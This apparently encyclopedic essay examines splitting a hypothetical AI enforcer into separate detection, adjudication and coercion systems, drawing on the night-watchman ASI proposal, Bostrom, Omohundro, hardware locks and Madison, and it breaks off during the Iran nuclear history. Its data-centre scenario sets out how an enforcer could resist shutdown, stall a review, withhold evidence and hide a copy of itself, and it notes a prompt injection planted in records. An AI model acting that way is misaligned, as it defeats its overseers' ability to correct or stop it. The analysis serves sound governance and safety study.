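# Dividing AI enforcement power among separate systems for detection, adjudication and coercion

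## What an AI enforcer would do and why its power is a concern

An AI enforcer is an AI system, or group of systems, that finds violations of a rule, judges them and stops them. Nobody has built one on a world scale. The idea comes from discussions of what governments should do once AI systems outperform people at nearly everything. At that point, a small group with the right software might be able to make a pathogen or train a dangerous AI of its own. The proposed rules are usually few, such as a ban on weapons of mass destruction or on unsafe AI training.

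Enforcing any rule takes three kinds of work. Detection is gathering and reading evidence that someone may have broken the rule. Adjudication is deciding from that evidence whether they did and what response the rule allows. Coercion is physically or digitally stopping, disabling or seizing something against its owner's will. When a driver speeds, a roadside camera detects it, a magistrate adjudicates the case, and a bailiff coerces by towing the car if the fine goes unpaid. A unitary enforcer is one goal-directed AI system that does all three. A split enforcer gives detection, adjudication and coercion to separate AI systems under separate control.

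### Why some writers want one

*A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*, an essay by an alignment researcher who spent a week on the question at the research group Forethought, makes the case for an AI enforcer. ASI stands for artificial superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human. The essay assumes that engineers have solved alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the aims its makers intend, and argues that the world would still be dangerous. If many people have access to powerful AI, small groups could commit major acts of bioterrorism. If only one or two governments have it, a government that is falling behind might start a nuclear war rather than let an enemy gain a decisive advantage. The essay allows that a conventional treaty, with each side checking the other's training procedures, might be enough if progress is gradual. It proposes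 the enforcer for a faster scenario, in which the United States and China are racing to build superintelligence and the transition from human decision-making takes a year or two. An enforcer that both governments trusted could then be the centrepiece of a treaty that ends the race.

An older term for the kind of order this could create is "singleton". *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and to control the major features of its domain. A world democracy, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine could be one. Bostrom, a philosopher, saw the attraction in coordination, because a singleton could end arms races that no state can safely leave on its own. A machine singleton might go almost unnoticed in daily life, acting only as a "subtle enforcer of certain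 background conditions". The drawback is that everything depends on one agency. A badly run state loses people to emigration, falls behind its competitors and may face intervention from its neighbours, but a bad singleton would face none of these pressures because there would be no states outside it.

Bostrom also pointed out that a singleton could contain many agents with different goals, as a liberal democracy does. Dividing an enforcer into parts therefore does not by itself stop it from being a singleton. If the parts together can defeat every outside challenge, the world still depends on a single enforcer.

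### The night watchman's mandate

The essay takes its name from the night-watchman state, an idea that the philosopher Robert Nozick popularised. Such a state protects people from violence and theft, preserves the monopoly on force it needs to do so, and does nothing else. The AI version would play this role among nations. It would stop countries from invading one another, prevent large-scale bioterrorism, and stop anyone from building a comparably powerful ASI that is not aligned to it. National police would still handle one-off murders. If the night watchman saw Russia preparing to invade Poland, it would first tell Russia that the invasion could not succeed. If Russia went ahead, the AI would destroy the weapons without injuring people.

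The night watchman's role is meant to be modest, but it would have many duties under the proposal. To prevent rival ASIs, it would either block the training runs that might produce them or audit the results, perhaps with extensive oversight of the training itself. Because countries would not accept a permanent limit on their own AI, the night watchman should keep improving itself so that it can safely tolerate increasingly strong systems elsewhere. It might fund this by earning resources in the world economy. It should resist attempts to shut it down or change its aims, except through procedures that the founding powers agree on at the start. It should also prevent premature claims to outer space, AI-enforced authoritarianism that could become permanent, and extortion in negotiations between states.

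Several readers who commented on the essay thought the extra duties revealed how much power the enforcer would have. One wrote that any such body would have to restrict access to space, monitor AI training, hold a credible monopoly on violence and watch closely enough to prevent its own overthrow, and found this alarmingly close to global authoritarianism. Another asked what the night watchman would do if Beijing sent police officers to Taiwan to arrest people. Someone would have to decide whether that was an invasion, and in the basic proposal that decision falls largely to the system that would use force. The essay suggests a panel or court for unclear cases, and briefly mentions a variant in which separate systems choose the actions, check them against the mandate and carry them out.

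### Why a modest goal can call for more power

A system can have reason to gather all these powers without valuing power for its own sake. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made an early and influential version of this argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007). He held that sufficiently advanced goal-seeking systems of any design will tend to improve themselves, guard their goals against modification, protect themselves from harm and acquire resources. He called these tendencies "drives", meaning that they will be present unless designers explicitly counteract them.

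His example was a chess-playing robot. Once switched off, the robot plays no more games, so by its own scoring almost any action that keeps it running beats letting itself be unplugged. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, reported that his nine-year-old nephew easily explained this point to friends, while adult audiences had shouted at Omohundro over it. It is unclear whether restrictions would help. In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a 2008 talk, Omohundro (2009) imagined designers who forbid such a system to edit its own code. If editing the code would serve its goal, the system would treat the prohibition as another problem to solve, and it might build a second agent to run the computations that it cannot run itself.

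Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave the general claim its usual name, the instrumental convergence thesis. It holds that some intermediate goals raise the chance of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He listed self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, better cognition, better technology and more resources. Bostrom disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. Filing a tax return, for example, is a fairly convergent goal today, but people don't feel an urge to do it. His 2014 book on superintelligence includes the thesis, and a summary published that year by IEET, an institute concerned with the ethics of new technology, calls the convergent goals "good tricks". If Anyone Builds It's *Instrumental Convergence*, an online companion to a more recent book, compares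 them to stopping for fuel, which nearly all drivers need to do wherever they are going.

These writers describe what can be called instrumental pressure, the reason a goal gives a system to gain resources, information, force or security as means to that goal. Bostrom argues in a footnote that even a small goal can produce a lot of this pressure. His example is an agent whose only aim is to make 32 paperclips, and which always picks the action with the highest expected success. Once it has made them, it is almost but never completely certain that it has succeeded, and the limit on the number of paperclips doesn't limit how much certainty it seeks. It can count them again, test them against the specification, and build better instruments for the testing. Each check adds less certainty than the one before, but the agent keeps checking and gathering the means to check as long as this sacrifices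 nothing it cares about and no other action scores higher.

Bostrom states several conditions on this argument. Where resources are hard to acquire, or rivals of similar strength already hold them, an agent may find that getting more is not worthwhile. The thesis also cannot be used to predict specific actions. It applies to agents that choose actions to advance a goal that extends into the future. A program that labels one photograph and stops is a poor fit, which is one reason designers are drawn to narrow systems. Later mathematical work has made parts of the claim precise for idealised agents. Instrumental pressure is a reason for action whose strength depends on the goal, the effort required and the opposition the agent faces.

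An enforcer is an awkward case because its goal puts it close to the means of power from the start. The night watchman's duties match the intermediate goals on Bostrom's list. It would resist shutdown, which is self-preservation, and resist changes to its aims, which keeps its final goals intact. It would also improve itself, which covers cognition and, in practice, technology, and gain resources by trading in the world economy. The night watchman's founders would write these goals into its job, whereas a chess robot would have to discover them for itself.

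There would be good reasons to expand the night watchman's powers, but those reasons have no obvious stopping point. The author expects large threats such as an invasion to be easy to see and bioterrorism to be somewhat harder, and asks for surveillance that intrudes as little as possible. But someone can prepare a virus in a small room, and every room the night watchman cannot see leaves some chance of catastrophe, so its main duty always favours adding more sensors. It must also be able to defeat the strongest state that might defy it, so it needs more force whenever that state rearms. Shutdown is harder still. If most of the major powers vote to retire the night watchman and one of them disputes the vote, it must judge a case about its own survival by deciding whether it faces the agreed procedure or an attack on its integrity.

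The essay answers this concern with its opening assumption that the ASI is aligned and will therefore keep to its purview. This may be right, and Bostrom also warned against assuming that every singleton would micro-manage or expand its own powers. But the essay relies heavily on this assumption, and one commenter doubted it on empirical grounds. Training a model on one narrow behaviour has turned out to change its behaviour in unrelated areas, so the commenter argued that a night watchman would probably acquire values beyond those its role requires, and that the signatories would know this when they chose it. The commenter concluded that something like the division of labour in the essay's variant would be necessary.

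Some of the pressure would also come from people. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, considers a superintelligent authority with a limited mandate and argues that if it can do any task better than any human institution, the pressure to hand it more tasks is "structural and unrelenting". Parliaments delegate to central banks because they can monitor a bank's performance and take the power back. That relation may be reversed with a superintelligent agent, which would understand its overseers far better than they understand it. Perfect alignment would not remove this difficulty, because a government might ask an obedient enforcer to police tax evasion as well, and the enforcer might do it very well.

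### One suspected data centre

Suppose a treaty bans AI training runs above a set size, measured by the number of arithmetic operations a run uses. The signatories use a unitary enforcer whose goal is that no run above the limit ever finishes. The treaty covers 1,000 data centres, the buildings where companies train and run AI systems on specialised chips. Ten of them are violating the ban, but the enforcer has not established which ones or how many.

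At one site the electricity meter shows a heavy, steady load for three weeks. A large training run would produce that pattern, but so might renting the chips to hundreds of small customers. The enforcer asks for the chips' usage records, which the operator could have falsified. This is the first point at which more power would help the enforcer, because cameras in the building, a tap on the network cables or access to the engineers' messages would each reduce the doubt. Closer surveillance of all the sites would also make each suspicion more reliable. A detector that wrongly flags one in twenty of the 990 honest centres produces about 50 false suspects, alongside at most 10 real ones.

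The operator now explains that the load comes from four separate runs, each below the limit. The enforcer suspects that the engineers plan to merge the results into one large model. The treaty's drafters did not foresee this, so someone must decide whether four such runs count as one. The enforcer has a stake in that decision, which an outside court would not. If it accepts the explanation and the merger follows, it has failed at its goal. If it wrongly rejects the explanation, an honest company loses some weeks of work, but this does not affect the enforcer's success if its goal counts only finished runs. Unless its designers have penalized false accusations, the enforcer does better with a broad reading of the rule, a low standard of proof and no appeals.

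The enforcer rules against the site and moves to shut it down. It can ask the grid operator to cut the power, but the site has generators. It can send a command that disables the chips, but the site's operator has disconnected them from the outside network. The host government, which thinks the ruling is wrong, posts soldiers at the gate. An enforcer with its own control of the grid, a hidden switch in every chip and a force larger than the host's army would overcome all three obstacles. It would need to have these in place beforehand, because they would be hard to acquire during a dispute. They would work just as well against the 990 honest centres, or against a hospital on the same grid.

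Suppose the site shuts down. The enforcer cannot be certain that the operator has not copied the half-trained model to another building, so it has reason to search other buildings repeatedly. Meanwhile, the host government persuades the other signatories to consider suspending the enforcer for 90 days while a commission reviews the case. Nine cheating centres are still running, or all ten if this site was not cheating, and some of them may be able to finish within 90 days. The enforcer's goal therefore gives it reason to delay the commission, withhold anything that would help the case for suspension, and keep a copy of itself running somewhere out of reach. It has these reasons even if its ruling was a mistake and the commission is right to investigate.

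In a unitary enforcer, each gain also makes the others more useful. The network taps that expose a hidden training run can also expose a ministry's plan to suspend the enforcer, and the machines that can seize a data centre can also guard the enforcer's own. If the signatories divided the work, one system would read the evidence but have no physical control. Another would rule on the case file without gathering evidence, and a third could cut power to a data centre, but only after receiving a ruling. No single system could then do most of what the unitary enforcer had reason to do at that site. Dividing the work might remove those reasons, or it might leave each system with some of them, and the three might then find ways to act on them together.

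## Designs that separate the three functions

In a split enforcer, each function must belong to a different AI system that lacks the means to perform the other two. Different people or institutions must control those systems, so that nobody can change or command all of them alone. An enforcer with one module that reads electricity meters, another that weighs evidence and another that switches off power would still be unitary if the same people controlled all the modules and each module could call on the others at will.

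In practice, the first condition is a list of what each system cannot do. *AgentCity* (2026), a design for economies in which AI agents work for one another, divides power this way. Its legislative branch writes rules but cannot carry them out, its executing software works within the rules but cannot alter them, and a human-governed adjudication branch oversees both but cannot start legislation or execution. Access controls in the code impose these limits, so the limits hold even if an agent ignores its instructions.

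Under the hypothetical treaty on training runs, the adjudicator could send a case file back with questions but could not install a camera in the data centre, and the coercion system could not choose which site to shut down. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a treaty much like it, which would limit the number of operations in a training run. Inspectors would verify compliance by tracking AI chips and checking how their owners use them. Governments could have a single system enforce such limits or divide the work among separate systems.

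### Degrees of separation

In the weakest form of separation, an operator runs the same model three times on the suspected data centre, with a different prompt (written instructions) each time. One run reads the meter and the chip records and writes a case file, another rules on the file, and a third turns the ruling into a command to the grid. In *Role Architectures*, a proposal for organising language models into teams, Drexler (2023) points out that similar roles may need only different prompts. Each run can start from the same fixed model with no memory of earlier runs. This arrangement has some value, because the ruling has to rest on a file that a human can read afterwards. But a model that mistakes rented chips for a training run when it reads the meter will probably make the same mistake when it rules. Whoever writes the prompts also controls all three functions, so this is still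 a unitary enforcer.

Giving each role its own copy of the model, with its own machine, memory and passwords, limits what an intruder can gain. Suppose a saboteur hides text in the usage records that instructs any AI reading them to shut down a competitor's site. The copy that reads the records might try to comply, but it couldn't, because it has no password for the grid. It could still pass the hidden text along in the case file, and the next copy would likely be fooled too, because the copies are identical.

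Differently trained models make that less likely. Engineers could train the detection system on meter readings and penalise it for missing illegal runs. They could train the adjudicator on decided cases and penalise it just as heavily for wrongful findings of guilt. An adjudicator trained this way would have less incentive than the unitary enforcer had to reject the operator's claim that the load comes from four separate runs, and might accept it or ask for better evidence. If one company trained all the models, however, a single employee could plant the same hidden flaw in each.

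Buying the systems from different suppliers prevents that employee from reaching the other systems. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III*, apply the same idea to the security processors that would police AI chips. Two blocs of countries that distrust each other would each design and build one processor, everything would pass through both, and the chip would lock down if their outputs differed. A country outside both blocs could trust the result as long as the blocs were not colluding. Duplication would raise the cost of the security processors, perhaps from 5 per cent of the chip's cost to 10 per cent, which Aarne and Petrie think buyers could bear. But using different suppliers does not protect against misuse by the customer. If one treaty agency buys and runs all three systems, its director can use them against a country that has fallen out of favour.

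To prevent this, the signatories could put a different institution in charge of each function. An inspectorate would run the detection system, a court the adjudicator and an enforcement agency the coercion system, each with its own staff, budget and method of appointment. The rules for changing the systems matter as much as the rules for running them. In *AgentCity*, agents may set budgets and deadlines for their work, but only humans can set the thresholds that determine when the software freezes an agent or how it scores one. Similarly, the enforcement agency must have no say in training the court's model to weigh evidence. A corrupt director could then no longer arrange a case from start to finish. But the enforcement agency would still have equipment that can cut the power without a court ruling, and only law and habit would restrain it, much as they restrain police forces now.

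A lock on the data centre's circuit breaker would prevent the enforcement agency from acting alone, even if its officers or its AI tried to. The breaker would open only when it received an order bearing the court's cryptographic signature. The lock could not make the agency carry out an order, however. If the agency's officers sided with the host government and did nothing, the site would keep running.

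These degrees run roughly from weak to strong, but each deals with a different threat, and designers can combine them in other ways. Three institutions that all rent the same model are well protected against a corrupt director but poorly protected against a flaw in the model. A lock on a single model in three roles would do very little, because the model that needed an order to act would also write the order.

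### How a lock works

Nuclear weapons provide the best-known example. Around 1960, by one account, American inspectors visited an airfield in Germany where a foreign pilot sat in an aircraft loaded with working American nuclear weapons. The only sign of American control was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine. When asked what he would do about an unauthorized takeoff, the sentry said he would shoot the pilot, and an inspector told him to shoot the bomb instead. The United States later fitted many of its weapons with permissive action links, which keep a weapon from working until someone enters a code. In the more advanced versions, too many wrong codes or an attempt to bypass the device disables the weapon until it goes back to the factory.

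The US Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapons Surety Program* (2013), which sets the present policy, uses the term "use control" for measures that allow authorised use of a weapon and "prevent or delay" unauthorised use. These measures include the weapon's design, operating procedures, security and safety rules. The directive defines "prevent" as minimising the possibility of an event, without absolute assurance. That caution seems sensible, since the unlock code at American missile silos was reportedly once eight zeros. The arrangement separates the officers who hold a weapon from the President, who alone has the authority to order a launch, but it provides no separate adjudicator.

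The proposed lock for AI chips is a digital licence. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) explains how a chip could check that a licence is genuine. The licensing authority signs each licence with a private key. The chip stores the matching public key in memory that nobody can alter, and uses it to check the signature. A licence can carry the identity number of one chip, so that an operator cannot reuse it on another, and can state how much computation the chip may perform. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) adds that an authority could require a signature for each training run.

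A command to stop would be unreliable on such a chip, because the owner controls what information reaches it and could block the command. The same report concludes that the only dependable remote off-switch is a licence that expires. The chip stops unless someone renews the licence. Disconnecting the chips at the suspected data centre from the outside network would therefore no longer protect the operator, because the licences would still expire.

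Expiring licences can make shutdown too easy, however, so the number of required signatures becomes important. Suppose five governments hold keys and have promised to follow the adjudicator's rulings. If a chip needs *k* of the five signatures to keep running, then 6 − *k* governments must withhold theirs to stop it:

- If one signature is enough, all five governments must agree to a shutdown.
- If the chip needs three signatures, any three governments can shut it down by refusing to sign.
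- If the chip needs all five, any one government can shut it down.

Aarne and Petrie suggest the first arrangement as a protection against abuse, since it would take a consensus among the major states to disable anyone's chips. It would protect the 990 honest data centres well, but if the host of a cheating centre holds one of the five keys, it can keep that centre running by itself. If all five signatures were required to keep chips running, one hostile government could shut down an honest rival's data centres without any ruling. Under a majority rule, no single government could do either, but a host with two allies could still block a shutdown order, and three governments acting together could still shut down a centre that had been acquitted.

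The designers must also decide what happens when the adjudicator does not respond. If a cyberattack takes the court offline, expiring licences would eventually stop every data centre, including those that had broken no rules. Aarne and Petrie propose that chips always allow some minimum use, such as any computation on a small cluster with limited network connections, or running models that an authority has already approved as safe. In *AgentCity*, an automatic freeze halts suspect activity if the human adjudicators fail to act on a warning. That may be sensible for software that can resume an hour later, but it lets coercion go ahead without an order. Anyone who could flood the adjudicators with warnings could then use the freeze to attack others.

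Another design builds the rule into the chip. Aarne and Petrie describe chips that would block any training run above a set size unless the model had passed certain safety checks. Detection, adjudication and coercion would then all happen in one sealed device. This is a unitary enforcer with hardly any discretion, and most of the power belongs to whoever can update the rule. Aarne and Petrie would require all or most participating states to sign each update. They doubt that a chip could recognise every dangerous computation, partly because the harm often depends on what people do with the results. They also warn that one state might secretly find a way around the chips, then refuse to sign the update that would close the gap, leaving it the only state free of the rules.

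However strong its cryptography, a lock can check only who signed an order, not whether the facts behind it are true. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026), which separates the AI agents that propose an action from the rule-based engine that permits it, makes its dependence on trustworthy inputs explicit. No other part of the system can widen what the engine permits as long as the components that certify its inputs are intact. An attacker who corrupts one of those components does not need to break the lock. At the data centre, the weak point would be the chip usage records. If someone falsified them, an honest court could sign a genuine order against an innocent site, and the breaker would open as designed.

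None of the chip hardware was ready when these proposals appeared. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) described the sealed units, in which a small supervising processor monitors every instruction and data transfer on the main chip, as a concept that still needed significant research. A lock on an ordinary circuit breaker would be much simpler, but it would not affect a site with its own generators.

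### The night watchman in three parts

*A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* describes, in only a few lines, a three-system variant modeled on the three branches of the US federal government. One AI system decides what actions would keep the peace, another verifies that those actions fall within the night watchman's mandate, and a third carries them out.

Unlike a full division into detection, adjudication and coercion, this design has no separate system for detection, so the system that decides presumably does that work too. At the suspected data centre, that system would read the meter, conclude that the four runs were really one, and propose cutting the power. The verifying system would then check whether stopping an oversized training run is within the mandate. It plainly is, so the proposal would pass and the third system would cut the power, even though no other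 system had checked whether the oversized run existed. The mandate check would catch an enforcer that tried to police tax evasion, but it could easily miss a misread meter.

The verifying system can also only approve or reject proposals, so the deciding system controls which measures are considered. If the verifier blocks a shutdown, the deciding system can propose a network tap or a 48-hour suspension, and keep proposing measures until one passes. A court has more control when it can choose the remedy or close the case.

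Humans have no fixed role in the three systems, and even the panel for unclear cases need not be human. The essay also considers telling the AI to simulate a panel of people and follow what they would agree on. That would largely undo the separation if the simulation ran inside the system proposing the action, because that system would be predicting the judgment on its own proposal.

### The freedom tag

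In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom (2019) considers what a society would have to do if somebody discovered an easy way to cause mass destruction with materials available everywhere. To show how intensive the policing might need to be, he describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck. The tag has cameras and microphones and continuously uploads encrypted video and audio. AI classifies the wearer's activities, hand movements and nearby objects, and sends anything suspicious to a monitoring station.

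A human "freedom officer" at the station watches the feed and decides whether to ask the wearer for an explanation or a better view, or to dispatch an inspector, a police unit or a drone. If the wearer persists after repeated warnings, the police may make an arrest. Software blurs intimate parts of the body and can hide faces and names until an investigation needs them. Other AI systems and people watch the officers for abuse. Bostrom calculates that the scheme would cost about $140 per person per year, or less than 1 per cent of world GDP.

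In Bostrom's scheme, AI detects, a human officer judges and a separate unit acts. But the officer who judges the case also sends the unit, and no outside court has to approve the dispatch, so a single institution is apparently in charge of all three functions. Bostrom divides the work mainly because there is far too much video for people to watch, and he relies on monitoring to restrain the officers.

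The software also has more power than its place at the bottom of the chain suggests, because officers can dismiss its false alarms but never see the feeds it doesn't flag. If the treaty used the same arrangement for data centres, officers could request records or send inspectors to clear the 50 or so honest sites that the software wrongly flagged. But if someone had altered the software to ignore one company's buildings, officers would never review those sites, and the absence of cases would look like compliance.

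Bostrom argues that some inventions could make policing as strong as the Panopticon's necessary for civilisation to survive, but he does not recommend building it. He says such surveillance could protect despotic governments from rebellion and let an intolerant majority impose its views, and he offers no overall judgment on whether the protection would be worth these risks.

### Drexler's agency architecture

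Eric Drexler approaches the problem from a different direction. Drexler, in *The Open Agency Model*, objects to the habit of imagining advanced AI as one agent that holds goals, makes secret plans and acts on them. He proposes organising AI systems as people organise large projects, with different groups for planning, selection, construction and auditing. A restatement in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* gives the architecture four roles:

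- AI models compete to propose plans and to criticise one another's proposals.
- Humans choose a plan, with advice from AI systems that compete to find problems.
- Specialised AI agents carry out the plan in small steps, on a budget and a schedule.
- Other AI systems monitor the work and report to humans, who can revise the plan.

Drexler designed this for tasks like building a factory or developing a drug, so it needs some adjustment for law enforcement. Several models might respond to the suspicious meter reading by proposing to request records, send an inspector or cut the power for two days. Critics might point out that the site's generators would keep it running through a power cut. A human panel chooses the inspection, and a specialised agent arranges it within limits on cost and duration. The monitoring systems then report whether the inspector kept to the plan or also copied unrelated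 customers' files.

The architecture adds oversight of the enforcer's own conduct, which detection, adjudication and coercion leave out. It also limits the time and money for each task, whereas the unitary enforcer could keep searching buildings indefinitely. But it gives nobody the job of deciding whether the operator broke the rule. The humans who choose a plan resemble project managers more than judges, and they may want results. A treaty would have to require a separate finding of guilt, with a chance for the operator to answer, before the panel could choose a coercive plan.

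Drexler cautions that "division of labor does not imply division of competence". His architecture describes roles and the relations between them, but one very capable model could fill any or all of the roles. This caution applies to every design of this kind. A design with four roles can therefore have the weakest degree of separation or a much stronger one. Drexler favours diverse systems with limited communication, which he expects to make collusion difficult, but the roles alone do not guarantee this.

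One commenter on the proposal thought that an organisation that relied on many human decisions would be too slow to defeat a hostile AI. Another replied that an AI model trained on human preferences could evaluate the plans, so the whole process could run in real time. This answer solves the speed problem by giving up the human choice that *Role Architectures* puts at the centre of the design. The trade-off is less severe in some enforcement cases than in others. A training run that has already lasted three weeks leaves time for a panel to meet, but the release of a virus may not.

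*An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, a 2022 draft by davidad, proposes a related plan in which humans decide much earlier. It separates modelling the world, planning and acting. Human stakeholders would review a complete policy before anyone deployed it, aided by mathematical checks that it met agreed safety conditions in the model. The policy would then operate for a fixed period, possibly decades, and assign short tasks to narrower systems. In the data centre case, humans would approve the procedure for shutting down sites but not each shutdown. Much would depend on whether the model covered cases like the four runs. Davidad has since marked the draft as largely outdated and replaced it with a research programme called Safeguarded AI.

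### Comparing the designs

A sketch that a new contributor posted to an online forum in 2026 comes closer to separating the three functions, although the moderators said it fell slightly short of their standard for new users. Monitoring agents assemble a file of evidence, an AI arbiter with no long-term memory rules on it, and narrow agents with limited lifetimes carry out the ruling. The author says two problems remain unsolved. An arbiter that always rules in one direction could become as dangerous as an enforcer, and the sketch does not work out how to oversee it. There may also be too little time to reverse a mistake in very fast environments, especially where agents change the physical world.

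| Design | Who detects | Who judges | Who acts | Where humans sit | Separation specified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Night watchman in three parts | No dedicated system | One system decides and another checks the mandate | A third AI system | Possibly on a panel for unclear cases; major powers can amend the mandate | Separate systems |
| Freedom tag | AI that classifies video and audio | A human officer | An inspector, police unit or drone | Judging each flagged case and watching the officers | Separate roles, apparently in one institution |
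| Agency architecture | No dedicated system; monitors watch the work | Humans choose between plans, with AI advice | Specialised AI agents | Choosing and revising plans | Separate roles, which one model could fill |
| 2026 forum sketch | Monitoring agents | An AI arbiter | Narrow, short-lived agents | Not specified | Separate systems |

None of the four includes a lock, and none puts a different institution in charge of each function. A full split for the training-run treaty would have to add both. An inspectorate would send the case file on the suspected data centre to a court, where the adjudicating AI would draft a ruling and human judges would hear the operator's explanation before signing anything. The order might allow the enforcement agency to cut the power to one named building for 72 hours, and the breaker would accept it once, for that building only. Since the site has generators,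 the agency would have to return to the court for permission to disable them. It would have no means to remove the soldiers at the gate, so the signatories would have to deal with the host government themselves. The split enforcer would therefore be weaker than the unitary one in the situation where the unitary one had most reason to build up its force.

### Dividing by subject, and rivals that watch each other

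The night-watchman essay offers two other ways to avoid relying on one system, neither of which separates the functions. One is to divide the work by subject. One AI would guard against biological threats, another would prevent the deployment of unsafe AI, and another would negotiate between countries. Each could still be a unitary enforcer within its own field. The system responsible for AI would read the meter, rule on the four runs and shut down the data centre by itself, and it would have the same reasons to seek cameras in every building. But its powers would not extend to laboratories, and the protection against pathogens might survive if it failed. Some cases would belong to more than one system, such as a data centre where someone is training a model to design viruses. Designers could also divide the work by both subject and function, which would require six systems for two subjects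 and three functions.

The other way is to have rival enforcers. If the United States and China could not agree on one night watchman, each could build its own. In the essay's example, the Chinese system would oversee the United States and its allies, and the American system would oversee everyone else. Each would detect, judge and coerce in the territory it oversees. If the suspected data centre were in Ohio, the Chinese night watchman would decide whether it had broken the treaty and would try to shut it down. Any restraint would come from the American system, which might be strong enough to stop it. The essay does not settle how the two would resolve such a dispute. Its example is a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, which one system would try to prevent and the other would try to protect from interference.

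Rivalry may be more useful inside a split enforcer, where the designers can decide in advance what happens when the blocs disagree. If the two blocs' processors on a chip give different outputs, the chip locks down, and neither bloc has to overpower the other. Aarne and Petrie also suggest that each bloc could build the tamper-proof casing for the other's chips, since each has a strong incentive to make a casing that its rival cannot open. They would not do the same with the processor that checks the licences, because a bloc that built its rival's processor could leave a flaw in it and later use that flaw to shut down the rival's chips.

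## What divided enforcement has achieved among human institutions

Governments have long divided detection, adjudication and coercion among people, but nobody has yet divided them among AI systems, so the evidence is indirect. Eighteenth-century constitutional writers gave reasons for dividing these powers within a state, and modern treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons show what can happen when states divide them to enforce rules on one another.

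### Separation and checks

Discussions of divided power often confuse separation, where each body keeps to one function, with checks, where one body can block another. In the data centre case, denying the inspectorate access to the circuit breaker is separation, and requiring the court's signature to use the breaker is a check. Either can exist without the other. Three agencies might each keep to their own function without being able to stop one another from abusing their positions. The two processors that Aarne and Petrie would put on an AI chip, one from each bloc, have the same function, but each can block the other by disagreeing.

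The best-known case for separation comes from the French judge Montesquieu in *The Spirit of the Laws* (1748). In Book XI, chapter 6, he distinguished the power to make laws, the power to deal with other states, and the power to punish crimes and settle disputes. He argued that a judge who also made the laws would have arbitrary control over people's lives, and that a judge who also held executive power could behave like an oppressor. The unitary enforcer resembles the judge with executive power, since it rules on the four training runs and then cuts the electricity itself. Montesquieu also wanted courts to be temporary, with members drawn from the people and serving only as long as needed. An AI adjudicator that starts each case with no memory of the last would be roughly equivalent.

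Montesquieu's theory of checks, in the same chapter, distinguishes the power to decide something from the power to prevent it, which is the right to cancel another body's decision. He thought the king should be able to prevent laws but not make them. He saw that bodies able to stop one another might do nothing, but argued that events would force them to act together. This answer is rather hopeful, and he had little evidence for it. Vile (1998), in *Montesquieu and the Separation of Powers*, points out that Montesquieu took much of the chapter from English writers and John Locke. According to the introduction to a modern edition of the chapter, *Of the Constitution of England*, the chapter has little to do with how England's government worked at the time.

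Forty years later, critics of the proposed US Constitution complained that it mixed the branches of government, for example by letting the president veto laws. Madison responded in *Federalist No. 47*, one of the newspaper essays that he, Hamilton and Jay published in 1787 and 1788 to argue for ratification. He agreed that gathering all powers in the same hands was tyranny, but he read Montesquieu as objecting only when one branch holds the whole power of another. Even the king in Montesquieu's model could veto laws and appoint judges.

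In Madison's interpretation, checks require some overlap, because a body with no part in another's work cannot stop it. The lock on the data centre's breaker is one such overlap, since it gives the court a small share in coercion, which a strict separation would forbid.

### Why Madison distrusted written limits

In *Federalist 48* (1788), Madison argued that experience had shown it was not enough to mark the boundaries of each branch in a constitution and trust to these "parchment barriers". The constitutions of Virginia and Pennsylvania separated the branches, but the legislatures of both states had still decided matters that belonged to the courts. Madison considered the legislature the most dangerous branch in a republic, partly because its powers were broad and hard to define, which made its encroachments easy to disguise.

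In a split enforcer, this worry applies most to detection. A court order can specify one building and a number of hours. It is much harder to define in advance how much evidence an inspectorate may collect, and the inspectorate could present almost any new camera or network tap as part of its job.

Madison's remedy in Federalist 51 was to give each branch the means to resist the others and its members a personal motive to use them. "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition," he wrote. A senator who lets the president take over the Senate's work becomes less important, so the senator's self-interest helps protect the Senate. To keep these motives independent, Madison wanted each branch to have as little influence as possible over the others' appointments and pay. He made an exception for judges, whom other branches would have to choose because the work needs special skill. He expected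 that a permanent post would soon free judges from any sense of dependence.

He also noticed that the branches would not be equally strong. To correct this, he proposed dividing the legislature into two houses and strengthening the executive with a veto. Designers of a split enforcer would similarly have to ask which part could overpower the others, since giving each part one function does not make them equal.

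The court would probably be the weakest of the three systems. Hamilton observed in *Federalist 78* (1788) that the executive holds the sword and the legislature the purse, while the courts have "neither force nor will, but merely judgment" and depend on the executive even to carry out their rulings. He concluded that courts are the least dangerous branch as long as they stay separate from the others, and that they need protection, above all through permanent tenure. A lock would put the court in a stronger position than Hamilton's judges, but it would restrain only people who have to go through the breaker, and a government with bombers would not have to.

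### Iran and the nuclear inspectors

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty bars most of its members from making nuclear weapons, and different bodies detect violations, judge them and coerce the violators. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, visit nuclear sites, measure the uranium and report anything they cannot account for. The agency's 35-country Board of Governors decides whether a state has broken its inspection agreement and can report it to the UN Security Council. The Council can impose sanctions or authorise force, but it has no army of its own, so states have to carry out the coercion.

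At first the process worked with Iran, though slowly. In September 2005, after inspectors uncovered a long history of undeclared nuclear work, the Board found Iran in non-compliance by 22 votes to 1, with 12 abstentions. It reported Iran to the Security Council the following February, and the Council imposed its first sanctions in December 2006, 15 months after the finding. In 2015 Iran accepted strict limits on uranium enrichment in exchange for relief from sanctions, and inspectors checked its compliance.

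The Iran nuclear deal began to fail when the United States, which had coercive power and disliked the deal, withdrew in 2018 and restored its own sanctions. Inspectors were still reporting that Iran was within the deal's limits. Iran started to exceed the limits a year later.

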